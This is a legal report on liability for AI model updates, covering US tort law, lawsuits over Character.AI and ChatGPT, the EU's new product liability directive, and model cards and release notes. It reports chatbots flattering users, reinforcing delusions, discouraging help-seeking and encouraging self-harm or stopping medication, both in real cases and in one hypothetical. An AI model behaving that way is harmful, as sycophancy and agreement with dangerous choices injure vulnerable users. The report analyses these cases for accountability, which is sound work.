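Courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, whether or not the employees write it down. If the people whose job is to judge a model's tone conclude that it flatters users, the company probably has notice, even if the executive who approved the release never heard about it.

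Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported a vague feeling that the model was "slightly off." Their reports are evidence that the company should have investigated, though they fall short of showing that it knew of a particular danger. A court could ask what a short investigation would have found and treat the company as if it had known that. The testers' doubts would therefore matter most in a negligence case.

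Records affect what a plaintiff can prove. Lawyers can question testers under oath and demand their messages, but people forget conversations after a year or two. A company may therefore be tempted to discourage testers from writing down their doubts. Without written doubts, the company would also find it harder to notice when several testers had the same concern. A judge could penalize a company that destroyed messages when it expected a lawsuit. As a partial remedy, Feldman suggests requiring the maker to prove that it could not have known of the effect, so that missing records would weaken the maker's case.

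Under federal evidence law, plaintiffs generally cannot use a company's later safety measures to prove negligence or a defect, so withdrawing an update would not count as an admission. California does not apply its version of this rule to strict liability claims. Courts often admit a company's own analysis of what went wrong, because an analysis is not a safety measure. A developer that publishes a frank account of a failed update therefore takes a legal risk, which could lead other developers to publish less.

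### Why "it can make mistakes" is a weak warning

A useful warning tells people what the danger is and how serious it is, so they can avoid it. "This chatbot can make mistakes" might persuade someone to check a date or a price, but it does not warn them that the chatbot may agree with a user's delusions, or that the danger may grow over a long conversation. "The model may change" is even less useful, because users cannot act on it.

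The Florida Attorney General makes a similar argument in the state's suit against OpenAI, alleging that the company never warned that ChatGPT might proactively suggest self-harm or violence. The state also says that advertisements promoted ChatGPT for health and business tasks without mentioning that it can be wrong. If that is true, the advertisements could have weakened even a general warning given elsewhere.

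Plaintiffs also have to show that a better warning would have made a difference. Stein notes that this is hard when most people do not read existing warnings. A short message during a risky conversation should therefore reach more people than a sentence in the terms of service. A warning does not excuse a design that the maker could reasonably have made safer.

Contract terms give a company little protection against claims for physical injury. Under the Restatement, sellers of new products cannot use disclaimers to avoid otherwise valid claims of this kind, so supplying a chatbot "as is" should not defeat them. But the rule applies only if the chatbot is a product, which courts have just begun to decide.

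### Can a user assume a risk that no one can describe?

A defendant that relies on assumption of risk can often show that an AI user chose to use the product, but will find it much harder to show that the user knew the risk. Under the majority rule that Stein describes, the plaintiff must have appreciated the nature and extent of the danger, not just known that the technology was new or complicated.

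In 1909, the Montana Supreme Court found that a carpenter had not assumed the risk of electrocution, because he was not an electrician and did not know the work was unsafe. In 1919, North Carolina's highest court found that a man who had worked with electric wires for more than a decade had assumed that risk. Courts also usually hold that people do not assume the risk of a defect they have not discovered. In a 1998 case, the court found that a woman had not assumed the risk that her breast implants would leak gel, because she did not know such a defect was possible.

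By the same reasoning, a user cannot assume the risk of an effect that the developer cannot describe. Stein comes close to this conclusion, writing that if researchers do not know the full risks, users "cannot be expected to fully understand" them either. She worries that defendants could then never use the defense, but she also sees an advantage, because a company that wants to use it would have to explain its product better.

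Her solution is to judge inexperienced users by what a reasonable person would have known. This would keep people from benefiting by staying ignorant of well-known dangers. It would make little difference when an update has an unknown effect, because a reasonable person would not know of it either. It could matter later, if the user kept using the model after newspapers had reported the problem.

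Courts have been more willing to apply the assumption-of-risk defense to people who choose something openly experimental. Stein cites *Schneider v. Revici* (1987), in which a federal appeals court held that a jury could find a patient had assumed the risk of an unconventional treatment when a conventional one was available. A volunteer who tests an unreleased model when they could have used the ordinary one is in a similar position, unlike someone who opens the same app as yesterday and receives a new version.

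### The chatbot lawsuits

Plaintiffs are now testing these rules in lawsuits against chatbot companies. So far, courts have mostly decided which claims may proceed, and have not established whether the alleged events happened or who was to blame.

#### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted to the app and fell in love with one of the characters. In February 2024 he killed himself moments after exchanging messages with that character. Garcia sued the company behind the app, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service, not a product, and that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words.

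In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida rejected most of these arguments for the time being. At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. She held that the app was a product for claims about its alleged defects, including the lack of age checks and the characters' humanlike mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. She was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech.

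The negligence and failure-to-warn claims also survived. The judge found that by releasing the app, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. She relied on Garcia's many allegations that they knew of the dangers. Garcia only had to allege that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of the dangers, not show that she had a history of following warnings. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so the case is unlikely to produce a verdict on these questions.

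The line between an app and its ideas is hard to apply to model updates. Age checks are clearly part of the app. But if an update makes a chatbot flatter people, the harm reaches them through words, even though a choice about training caused it. The judge wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects," which suggests that a plaintiff could challenge the training. However, she was one trial judge applying Florida law, and courts elsewhere have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products.

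#### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits over GPT-4o

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, discouraged him from seeking help and gave him information about methods. They later also alleged that OpenAI had weakened its instructions for handling conversations about self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use. It also said that his use of the product was unforeseeable.

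Adam Raine died on April 11, two weeks before OpenAI released its most sycophantic update, so that update cannot have contributed to his death. Earlier versions of GPT-4o may have had similar faults, though. Since one model name covers many versions, plaintiffs need to know which version produced each answer, and often only the developer has that information.

More suits over GPT-4o followed in November 2025. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California state courts before adding four more on October 14, 2026. The courts have combined many of the earlier cases in one coordinated proceeding, so a single judge can decide the questions they share. Newer suits cover other kinds of harm. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT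 designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive.

#### The suits by Florida and eight other states

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. It claims negligence, defective design, failure to warn, deceptive practices, fraud and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI ignored its own scientists' concerns and that Sam Altman personally pushed GPT-4o's launch without sufficient safety review.

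Florida relies on both main tests for a design defect. It argues that ordinary users would not expect a chatbot to suggest self-harm, and this argument would not require proof that OpenAI knew this might happen. It also says that OpenAI could have made a safer chatbot by listening to its scientists and keeping its safety teams. This second argument describes a better process more than a different design, and OpenAI could reasonably ask what the safer model would have looked like.

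The state also wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation of its consumer protection law. A violation counts as willful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so a company could face penalties for a problem it negligently overlooked.

A federal judge returned the case to Florida's courts in September, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026). That ruling decided only which court would hear the case. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the state has also asked for an order to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. Such an order would affect future updates directly, whereas damages would affect them only because the company would want to avoid paying again.

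On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. They allege that it misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and did not adequately disclose known risks. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values.

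OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect," according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules.

Under the eight states' approach, a state trying to show that a promise of safety was misleading may only need to prove that the company lacked good grounds for it, not that the company knew of a particular danger. But this works only if the company made such a promise, so a company that says little about an update is harder to sue for deception, even if the update is dangerous.

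### When federal law blocks claims about medical devices

Federal law can prevent an injured patient from suing the maker of a medical device. Congress has barred states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones, and the Supreme Court treats a successful injury claim as a state requirement. Whether a claim is barred depends largely on how the device reached the market.

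Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her Medtronic pacemaker failed. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker through a 510(k) notification, a process that mainly checks for equivalence to an older device. In Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), the Supreme Court allowed her claims to proceed because this process had not set safety requirements for the pacemaker's design. The Court noted that an average 510(k) review took 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval.

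In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), a catheter burst while a doctor was treating Charles Riegel's blocked artery. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that his claims could not proceed, because the FDA had given the catheter premarket approval. The maker of an approved device has to follow the design the FDA reviewed, so a jury could not demand a safer one. A patient can still sue a maker that broke a federal rule, but only if state law provides a matching claim.

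Since most AI devices have only 510(k) clearance, Lohr leaves most of their makers open to lawsuits. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) complicates this. Suppose an update to alarm software follows its plan but makes the alarms sound too late, and a patient dies.

If the device has premarket approval, the maker could argue that the FDA authorized this kind of change and the tests for it in advance, so a jury that demanded another test would be adding to the federal requirements. The patient's family could reply that Riegel protects designs that the FDA has reviewed, and that the agency never saw this version. The maker's argument is closer to the words of the statute. But if it succeeded, patients would have less protection against a version that no regulator had examined.

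If the device has only 510(k) clearance, the family has a better chance. The maker might still argue that the plan's acceptance criteria are specific federal requirements of the kind missing in Lohr. The answer may depend on whether the FDA imposed those criteria or accepted what the maker proposed.

With either kind of device, a maker that departs from its plan weakens its defense, because the family can argue that the maker broke a federal requirement. Records of how the maker tested each update would be important evidence. General chatbots such as ChatGPT have no FDA authorization, so their makers cannot use this defense.

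### New liability laws and bills

Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, so a developer sued over an unexpected effect can try to show that no reasonable developer would have anticipated it.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products nationwide, which would settle the main dispute in the Garcia case. Injured people, states and the US attorney general could sue developers over defective designs, missing warnings, broken promises and unreasonably dangerous products. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to waive people's rights or unreasonably limit their own liability.

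Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed almost the opposite for professional users in the RISE Act of June 2025. Developers would gain immunity from many claims over errors that occur when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems. In return, they would have to publish information about each model's design, performance and known failures, and update that information within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new failure.

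That exchange would encourage developers to disclose what they know, but they could not disclose an effect that nobody had discovered. A patient injured by such an effect would have a claim only against the doctor, who may have had no way to detect it. Sponsors would need to reintroduce either bill if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

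## How will the European Union's new liability rules treat updates?

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets new product liability rules that start to apply in the European Union on December 9, 2026. An injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless or knew of the danger. As in most US states, a developer can still avoid paying for an effect that nobody could have discovered. But the developer has to prove that nobody could have discovered it, and the European test is stricter than the test in those states.

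The directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", so a product launched on December 9 would have fallen under neither set of rules. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date to December 8, and the correction appeared in the EU's Official Journal in May 2026.

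Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud and whether or not users pay for it. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. A chatbot company could still argue that its model's answers fall outside the rules because, according to recital 13, information is not a product (European Parliament and Council, 2024). Recitals are explanatory paragraphs placed before the articles, and they guide courts but cannot override the articles. An injured user could reply that the complaint concerns the model that produced the answers, and that recital 13 also lists AI systems as software. The European Law Institute has published a paper, *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime*, on whether the rules cover AI chatbots and similar services.

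### When is an updated model defective?

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. Courts ask what the public at large may expect, rather than what one user expected. They must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users, and how any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after launch affects the product.

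Recital 32 comes close to describing emergent behavior. It makes companies liable for harm from "unexpected behaviour" if they designed a product that could develop it. A developer therefore cannot defend a dangerous answer simply by saying that nobody programmed it.

Warnings also protect a developer less than they do in the United States. According to recital 31, a company cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". A notice that the model may change or make mistakes would not make a dangerous update safe.

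Releasing a better version does not in itself make the previous one defective. A user could not win merely by showing that a company had withdrawn an update and replaced it, but a court may consider a recall or similar safety measure together with other evidence.

### Which injuries count?

Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for certain kinds of harm:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognized damage to psychological health
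- damage to property, other than the product itself or property used exclusively for work
- loss or corruption of data that the person does not use for work.

Recital 21 describes psychological damage as a medically certified condition that affects a person's general health and could require treatment. The grief that some Replika users described would rarely qualify on its own, but a psychotic episode that a psychiatrist diagnosed would. The rule may be looser in the Netherlands. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025) reports that the Dutch draft law does not expressly require medical recognition. National law also decides whether people can recover for pain and suffering.

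The directive does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination. Someone who loses €5,000 by following bad advice needs another claim, such as negligence or breach of contract, and so does a business whose software stops working after a model update.

The European Commission had proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to make some of those other claims easier. Under certain conditions, it would have let courts presume that a company's fault caused an AI system's output. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that EU lawmakers were divided over bringing such rules back.

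Where the directive does apply, Article 15 prevents companies from limiting or excluding their liability by contract. OpenAI's European terms accept responsibility for some losses only if they were foreseeable when the user agreed to the terms, but that clause could not reduce a claim under the directive for physical or psychiatric injury. National laws cannot cap compensation either. Germany previously capped it at €85 million, as Kiefer and Herlitz (2025) note in *Liability for software under the new European Product Liability Directive*.

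### Which defenses does a developer keep?

Two of the defenses in Article 11(1) matter most for updates. The company has to prove either of them:

- **Point (c), later defect.** The defect probably did not exist when the company placed the product on the market, or arose afterward.
- **Point (e), development risk.** The objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

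Article 11(2) removes the first defense when the defect comes from software (including updates), a connected digital service, a substantial modification or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as the cause is within the manufacturer's control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers keeps control of it and cannot argue that the model was safe at launch and became dangerous only through a later update. A company that keeps an old version available for customers who have pinned it also remains responsible if it leaves a dangerous fault in that version uncorrected.

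A developer can still use the development risk defense to escape liability for an undiscoverable effect of an update. Article 11(2) begins "By way of derogation from paragraph 1, point (c)" and never mentions point (e), which contains that defense. Some lawyers mistakenly read Article 11(2) as removing the development risk defense as well. Product Law Perspective, a legal blog, tells companies that they cannot use the defense when the defect results from software or an update within their control.

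The directive does make this defense harder to use, because it extends the period over which courts judge the state of knowledge. Under the 1985 rules, only knowledge at the time of launch counted. Point (e) now refers to the time of launch "or" the period in which the manufacturer controlled the product. Reading "or" to let a company choose whichever date suits it would bring back the argument that Article 11(2) removes, because the company could always claim that nobody at launch could have discovered a fault that an update introduced two years later. Recital 52 also counts against that reading, since it mentions only the period of control.

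Suppose an update in January has a harmful effect that no existing method could reveal, and researchers publish a suitable test in June. The company could probably use the defense for an injury in April, but probably not for one in September, because it still controlled the model when the test became available.

A business that builds on another company's model may be liable for updates to that model. If the maker of a clinic's app authorizes or consents to an update that makes the app defective, an injured patient can sue both the app's maker and the model's developer. The app's maker can then seek to recover from the developer any compensation it pays, unless it has validly waived that right. The directive allows a contractual waiver when the developer is a small enterprise.

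### What does "could be discovered" mean?

The 1985 directive already contained the development risk defense, and the leading case on it is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). UK law defined the defense by what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered". The Commission argued that this turned liability without fault into ordinary negligence. The Commission lost because it could not show that British courts would apply the law wrongly, but the judgment set out how the defense works.

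The test is objective. The court presumes that the producer was aware of the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge in any field, regardless of what the producer actually knew or what safety standards its industry normally followed. The only limit is that the knowledge must have been accessible at the time. The judges acknowledged that accessibility could be hard to interpret and left national courts to resolve any difficulties.

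A published sycophancy benchmark is clearly accessible to every AI developer, but a rival laboratory's unpublished experiment probably is not. Izquierdo Grau observes in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* that machine translation and AI have made scientific knowledge easier to reach, so companies will find it harder to claim ignorance.

The defense fails if the developer knew about the effect or reasonable testing would have found it. The important difference from most US states is in the treatment of unspecified effects such as OpenAI's goblin metaphors, which no reasonable test would have singled out. If a similar habit had injured someone, an American court following the Restatement would probably have excused the company for not warning about it. A European court could instead hold that the defect was discoverable because comparing word counts was a well-known technique.

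The developer would reply that a technique is useful only to someone who knows what to look for. If courts treated every behavior that some prompt could bring out as discoverable, the defense would hardly ever succeed. This objection is serious because lawmakers chose to keep the defense. But Article 11 has no exception for tests that are expensive or that few companies would think of running, and a company with automated testing might manage the millions of tests needed to find a one-in-a-million fault. A court could sensibly ask whether known methods, used on the scale then possible, would have exposed the fault, without requiring the developer to have guessed the exact prompt.

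Izquierdo Grau, writing about the Commission's 2022 proposal, would go further and deny the defense for unpredictable AI behavior altogether, or at least interpret it very narrowly. The argument is that unpredictability is a known feature of AI and therefore not an unknown risk. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), also discussing the proposal, describes a contrary reading, that a chatbot's unpredictable reasoning is beyond its maker's control. The maker of a therapy chatbot might then not be liable if the chatbot began to encourage self-harm.

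The final text makes the second view hard to defend, because the ability to supply updates is enough to count as control. But Izquierdo Grau's argument is also too broad. Everyone knows that new drugs can have unknown side effects, yet the defense still covers a particular side effect that nobody could have discovered. The argument is more convincing when researchers already know the kind of fault. After 2025, for example, no developer could plausibly claim not to know that a chatbot might reinforce delusions.

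### How can an injured person prove a defect?

A user may have little evidence beyond a saved conversation. Under Article 9, once the user presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the company must disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. For an update, that evidence could include the record of which version gave the answer, the test results for both versions and the testers' comments.

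The law firm Freshfields describes the possible disclosure of source code as a major concern for AI developers, but courts can restrict access to trade secrets. Test records would usually be more useful than source code, which would reveal little about how a language model behaves. A court can also require the company to present complicated evidence in a form people can understand. According to Freeman and colleagues, Denmark's draft law expressly lets courts order companies to compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's does not require new material and rules out fines for refusing.

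Under Article 10, a court must presume that a product is defective if the company withholds evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. When a chatbot gives fluent but dangerous advice, the malfunction may be less obvious.

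Two further presumptions are more useful in AI cases. If the product is defective and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the injured person needs to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning and cases in which someone would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. This second presumption suits opaque updates well, since even the developer's experts may be unable to say why the new version answered differently. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

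A company gains little by not testing. Although it would have no test results to disclose, it needs evidence to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect.

### A chatbot launched in 2025 and updated in 2027

In a hypothetical case, a company launches a chatbot in the EU in June 2025. In March 2027 it updates the model to make its tone warmer. The update also makes the model more likely to support users who want to stop taking medication, but the company does not notice. In May, a German woman with bipolar disorder stops taking lithium after the chatbot praises her decision. She has a severe manic episode and spends six weeks in hospital.

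#### Which rules apply?

The company launched the chatbot before December 9, 2026, so the 1985 rules apply unless the update was a substantial modification, which would legally make the modified chatbot a new product. If product safety rules set no threshold for substantial modification of such a product, Article 4(18) sets a test similar to the AI Act's. To qualify, the update must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

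The company's failure to foresee the effect therefore helps the woman. The company could argue that a warmer tone is not a change in performance, or that it had already mentioned changes in how the chatbot responds to distressed users in its risk assessment. But if it made the second argument, it would find it harder to claim later that nobody could have discovered the danger.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) also finds it unclear whether anyone makes a modified product available on the market, or puts it into service, when a system already in use starts to behave differently. The Blue Guide, which explains EU product rules, requires one of these steps in a similar test designed for firmware updates and separate patches. Recital 40 largely answers the question for liability, because a substantially modified product counts as newly available when the modification is actually made, in this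 case in March 2027.

Suppose the company tests both versions on 1,000 stored conversations about stopping medication. The old version supports stopping in 4 of them and the new version in 60. These results would be strong evidence that the update increased the risk. But the woman may need a court order to obtain them, and she can use the directive's disclosure rules only if the directive covers her case. The directive does not settle whether a plausible argument that the update was substantial is enough for a court to order disclosure, but a court could decide that it is.

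The answer matters a great deal:

| Question | 1985 rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Is a hosted chatbot a product? | Disputed | Yes |
| Does a psychiatric injury count? | Depends on national law | Yes, if medically recognized |
| Can the company argue that the defect arose after launch? | Yes | No, because it controls the updates |
| When does the court judge the state of knowledge? | At launch in 2025 | Also while the company controls the chatbot |
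| Do the new disclosure rules and presumptions apply? | No | Yes |

Kiefer and Herlitz explain that lawyers disagreed about whether the 1985 directive covered software that was not part of a physical object. National rules on psychiatric injury also differ. Finnish law, for example, already covers psychological harm, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). Under the old rules, the woman could easily lose her product liability claim and have to prove negligence instead.

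#### What must she show?

If the new rules apply, she must prove her injury, the defect and the link between them. Her hospital records show the injury. For the defect, she can argue that the public is entitled to expect a chatbot not to encourage people to stop essential medication, and the test results support that argument.

The causal link is harder to prove. The 60 conversations show that the new version gives dangerous answers more often, but people with bipolar disorder also stop taking lithium for other reasons. She could use her messages from the days before she stopped as evidence. If the technology made the link excessively difficult to prove, she would need to show only that the defect was a likely cause.

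#### Which defenses remain?

The company cannot rely on its terms of service or on the safety of the 2025 version. It can dispute that the chatbot was defective or that the defect caused her harm. It can also ask the court to reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault, for example by ignoring her doctor. But she was using the chatbot in a foreseeable way, and her illness may have affected her judgment.

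The development risk defense remains available in Germany, but it would almost certainly fail in this case. Sycophancy was a well-known problem by 2027, and the company could have compared the two versions on the same 1,000 conversations before release. The defense would be much stronger if the effect appeared only after months of daily use and no existing method could have revealed it. The company might then win in Germany but lose in Finland, which does not allow this defense.

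The new rules apply to any chatbot launched after December 8, 2026, including updates of any size. The size of an update matters mainly for time limits. The right to compensation normally expires 10 years after launch, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear, but a substantial modification starts a new period.

### Which countries are ready?

The EU's member states have argued about the development risk defense since the 1970s. Izquierdo Grau traces the debate to thalidomide, a drug that caused severe malformations in thousands of babies. The Commission's first proposal, in 1976, made manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects. The 1985 directive was a compromise that included the defense but let states exclude it.

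Article 18 continues that compromise. States can keep existing exclusions if they notify the Commission by December 9, 2026. They can add new ones only for specific categories of products, and each must be proportionate and serve a public interest.

Finland plans to keep excluding the development-risk defense for all products, while other states have so far taken the opposite position, according to CMS's *Transposition time updates*. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Hungary limits the defense for medicines used as instructed and Germany excludes it for genetically engineered products. Freeman and colleagues list Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden among the other states keeping it. Neither survey mentions a state that plans to exclude it for AI, although Article 18 could allow this.

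Many governments are late in writing the directive into national law. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had draft laws, and seven had taken only initial steps. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8, and the government published it on October 27 (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Austria had only a ministry draft on December 4, five days before the deadline.

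These delays matter because a directive does not apply directly to disputes between individuals and companies. Until Austria passes its law, someone injured there by an updated chatbot would have to rely on the country's 1988 product liability act. The courts should interpret that act in line with the directive as far as the act's wording allows.

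## What do model cards and changelogs tell users?

Developers publish model cards and system cards, which describe a model's uses, tests, results and limits, and changelogs, also called release notes, which list changes by date. These documents are a starting point for a customer deciding whether to rely on a new version, or for an injured user trying to show what a developer knew. OpenAI's documents have become more informative since 2024, but they still describe improvements more fully than what got worse.

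### From model cards to system cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They were concerned that hospitals, employers and police were using trained models with little information about how well those models worked. One of their examples was commercial face recognition, which had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors with darker-skinned women.

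The proposed card was one or two pages long, with nine sections covering topics including the model's intended uses, unsuitable uses, test data and results. Developers were to report results separately for different groups of people, and for combinations such as age and sex, because a good average can hide a high error rate in one group. The paper includes sample cards for a model that detects smiles and one that detects toxic comments.

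The developer was also to explain, under the card's "Model version" heading, how the version differed from previous ones, so that readers could match known faults to the right version. Mitchell and colleagues also hoped that people affected by a model could use its card "to pursue remedies."

A smile detector has one task, so its developer can list most of the conditions that matter. People use a chatbot for thousands of tasks, and its answers also depend on the filters, tools and standing instructions its developer adds. Developers therefore began to publish system cards, which cover both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023.

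System cards have since become very long. The one for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, according to the LessWrong commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. The commentary focuses on what has changed because new cards now appear so often. Few users will read 200 pages to find out how an update affects them, so many will depend on summaries like the commentary.

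### A model, a configuration or a change

A model card describes one model at one moment. A system card describes a model as tested with particular settings and safeguards. A changelog describes what changed between two versions.

Two products can share a model and still behave differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers a single model that the company released in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. If Anthropic changed those safeguards, Fable's users would receive different answers, but a card describing only the underlying model would still be accurate.

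A developer can also revise a card without changing the model. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the changelog mostly corrects errors in the document, such as wrong names on charts and inconsistent spelling. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of the company's cards, gives one date for each card, the day Google published or last updated it. The date for Gemini 4 Argon is October 13, 2026, but a customer can't tell from the list whether Google changed the model that day or only the card.

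### What OpenAI's release notes have reported

On August 12, 2024, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o with the stock phrase "Bug fixes and performance improvements," which it put in quotation marks itself. OpenAI reported that users tended to prefer the new version. It said it would like to explain exactly how the responses differed, but that how to measure and communicate such changes was still "an ongoing area of research."

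Nine days earlier, Ted Sanders of OpenAI had given a fuller explanation, which Willison (2024) reproduced. He wrote that training a model could be "more discovery than invention" and that OpenAI often did not know exactly what would come out. The company had long wanted to describe how each model differed but did not want to "give false confidence with a shallow story."

If a company lists three changes, readers may assume there are only three. But a vague note can also mislead, because readers may assume that nothing important has changed. A company can reduce both risks by stating what it compared, what it found and what it did not test. OpenAI's entry of November 5, 2024, included none of this. It identified which users had received an update to GPT-4o mini but gave no information about the update itself.

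The entry for the sycophantic update of April 25, 2025, is the kind of shallow story Sanders had warned about. OpenAI described better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes. Four days later, OpenAI reported in another entry that it had reversed the update because of "overly agreeable responses."

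OpenAI then admitted that its notes had contained too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates and to explain their known limitations, as it already did for major launches.

Two entries from the following month show some improvement. On June 7, 2025, OpenAI announced a more natural voice mode and warned that the update might occasionally reduce audio quality and that the voice still sometimes produced unintended sounds resembling advertisements, gibberish or background music. A day earlier, it had reported withdrawing a version of o4-mini because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. The release notes have no entry for that version's launch less than a week before, so anyone relying on them would have learned about the update only when OpenAI withdrew it.

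The table shows how OpenAI described changes to existing behavior or settings, and the new GPT-5.3 Instant, between January and May 2026.

| Date | What OpenAI reported | Drawback it mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| January 22 | GPT-5.2 Instant is more conversational and adapts its tone better | None |
| February 4 | OpenAI has reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time at some settings | One reduction was a mistake, now corrected |
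| February 10 | GPT-5.2 Instant is more measured and gives clearer advice | None |
| March 3 | GPT-5.3 Instant is more accurate and adds fewer unnecessary caveats | None |
| March 16 | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer teasing phrases | None |
| May 28 | GPT-5.5 Instant is easier to read and more natural | Users lose canvas, a feature for editing text and code |

In the five entries about Instant models, OpenAI mentioned no behavior that got worse. Perhaps none did, but OpenAI did not report having checked. Some of the improvements could also make the model worse for particular users. For example, a model that adds fewer caveats may be more pleasant for most people but less safe for someone who needed the warning.

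OpenAI sometimes reveals a fault only when it announces the correction. The March 16 entry mentions phrases such as "You'll never believe…," which implies that the model had been overusing them, but no earlier entry had reported the problem.

OpenAI was most candid in the February entry of the six. It dated each cut in thinking time, including the mistaken one at the "Extended" setting, and explained that it had made the deliberate cuts on January 10 because users preferred faster responses. But the release notes have no separate entry for that date, so someone who relied on them would not have known in January why answers had changed.

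### A system card for an incremental update

In May 2025, OpenAI published system cards for what it called "big new launches." By August 2026, it was also publishing them for smaller updates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) covers new versions of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, which replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT on August 6.

The July versions remained in use in Codex and ChatGPT Work, so the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to two models. OpenAI distinguished them in the card by month of release. It announced the update in a blog post, but two weeks later its model release notes still had no entry for the update.

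The card compares the new Sol with GPT-5.5 Instant on several subjects:

| Subject | Result for the August version of Sol |
|---|---|
| Factual errors on difficult questions | About 60% fewer |
| Health questions from professionals | Score rose from 38.4 to 54.0 |
| Simulated conversations about self-harm | Significantly worse |
| Simulated conversations about mental health and emotional reliance | No significant difference |
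| Attempts to bypass safety training | Similar to recent models |
| Sycophancy, tone and deception | No result reported |

The self-harm result is the kind of information that was missing in April 2025. OpenAI used another model to play difficult users, let the conversations develop, and measured how often the tested model's messages complied with OpenAI's safety policies. The new version did significantly worse than the old one. OpenAI released it, noting that experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

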